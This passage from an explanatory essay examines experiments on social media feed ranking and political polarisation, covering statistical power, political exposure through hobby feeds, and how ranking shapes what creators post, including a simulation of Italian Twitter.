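The null result for people who switched to X's ranked feed rules out a large effect on polarisation but not a small one. The standard error on the index of partisanship and affective polarisation was about 0.018, so the experiment could reliably detect an effect of 0.05. If the true effect were 0.027, the size Stray and colleagues found with their rankings, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of producing a significant result.

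Small experiments can also overstate effects. In the experiment on X, demoting hostile posts warmed participants' feelings by 2.11 degrees. The standard error was about one degree, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 2.8 degrees or more. When an underpowered experiment finds a significant effect, chance has often inflated the estimate, so the true effect may well be smaller.

### Politics that arrives through a hobby

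All these experiments varied either the whole feed or its political content. None isolated political posts that reached someone through an unrelated interest, so they can't show whether that kind of exposure changes opinions.

The participants in these experiments were also unlike the woodworker. Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. In the experiment that switched feeds on X, nearly half of the posts in the chronological feeds were political, even though those feeds showed only posts from accounts the participants followed.

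The ranking that added news comes closest to a test, because it matched news posts to each person's interests. But the researchers chose the outlets for their accuracy and political balance. An ordinary feed might instead show the woodworker a partisan rant about timber tariffs.

A proper experiment would recruit people who had never engaged with politics and remove strangers' political posts from the feeds of a randomly chosen half, changing nothing else. If hostile posts made up 1% of the woodworker's feed rather than 10.6%, and the effect of removing them shrank in proportion, it would fall from 2.11 degrees to about 0.2. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about 100 times as many people, so the experiment would need more than 70,000 participants instead of 727.

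The effect might not shrink in proportion. Someone with no settled view on tariffs may be easier to persuade than someone who argues about them every day, and Liu and colleagues suggest that opinions on less prominent issues could be easier to change. A single election post might also lead the woodworker to follow its author, and their exposure to politics would then no longer depend on their hobby.

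### How ranking changes what people post

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that experiments on individual users leave out half of the problem. Ranking gives some messages more attention, and over time people learn to post more of what spreads, which changes the posts available to everyone.

Suppose 10% of the posts in a craft community mention politics, and those posts get twice as much response as the others. If creators adjust what they post each month to match the response they received, the political share changes as follows, where p is the current share and w is how many times more response political posts get:

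next month's share = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w at 2, the share rises from 10% to 18% after one month, 31% after two and 47% after three. Real creators would adjust more slowly, and some would lose followers as they adjusted. But the woodworker would see the change even on a chronological feed, because the furniture makers they follow would post more about politics.

An experiment that gives different feeds to different users cannot detect this. Let S be the effect of the available posts on someone's opinions and R the extra effect of having them ranked. Both groups draw on the same posts, so comparing them gives:

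(S + R) − S = R

S cancels out, however large it is. A finding of no difference is therefore compatible with ranking having changed the political debate for everyone.

Clementson makes an argument but doesn't measure the effect. Creators do have an incentive to post what ranks well. In the data from X, the median post in the ranked feeds had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological ones. But the data don't measure how many creators have changed what they post to get that attention. Researchers could study this by tracking the same creators before and after a platform changed its ranking for everyone, as Meta did in 2022 when it reduced the weight of comments and shares on political posts. They would then have to separate the effect of the change from everything else that happened that year.

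Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them, partly because creators would have a reason to post differently. This is also a prediction, because their extension changed what participants saw but not what anyone earned by posting.

Researchers can use simulations to study some collective effects of changing feeds. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model estimates which posts each user sees, and the other estimates whether they retweet them. When the researchers switched every simulated user to a chronological feed, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more.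 The debate became less segregated in every simulated month, while engagement fell modestly.

Such a change could occur even if no individual's opinions moved, so it does not conflict with the null results from 2020. But the model reproduced the actual rises and falls in segregation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61. It also assumes that nobody retweets an account they did not retweet the month before, which leaves out the new follows that may explain the results on X. And it treats the posts of politicians and news outlets as fixed, so it cannot show how those posts would change if the ranking were removed.
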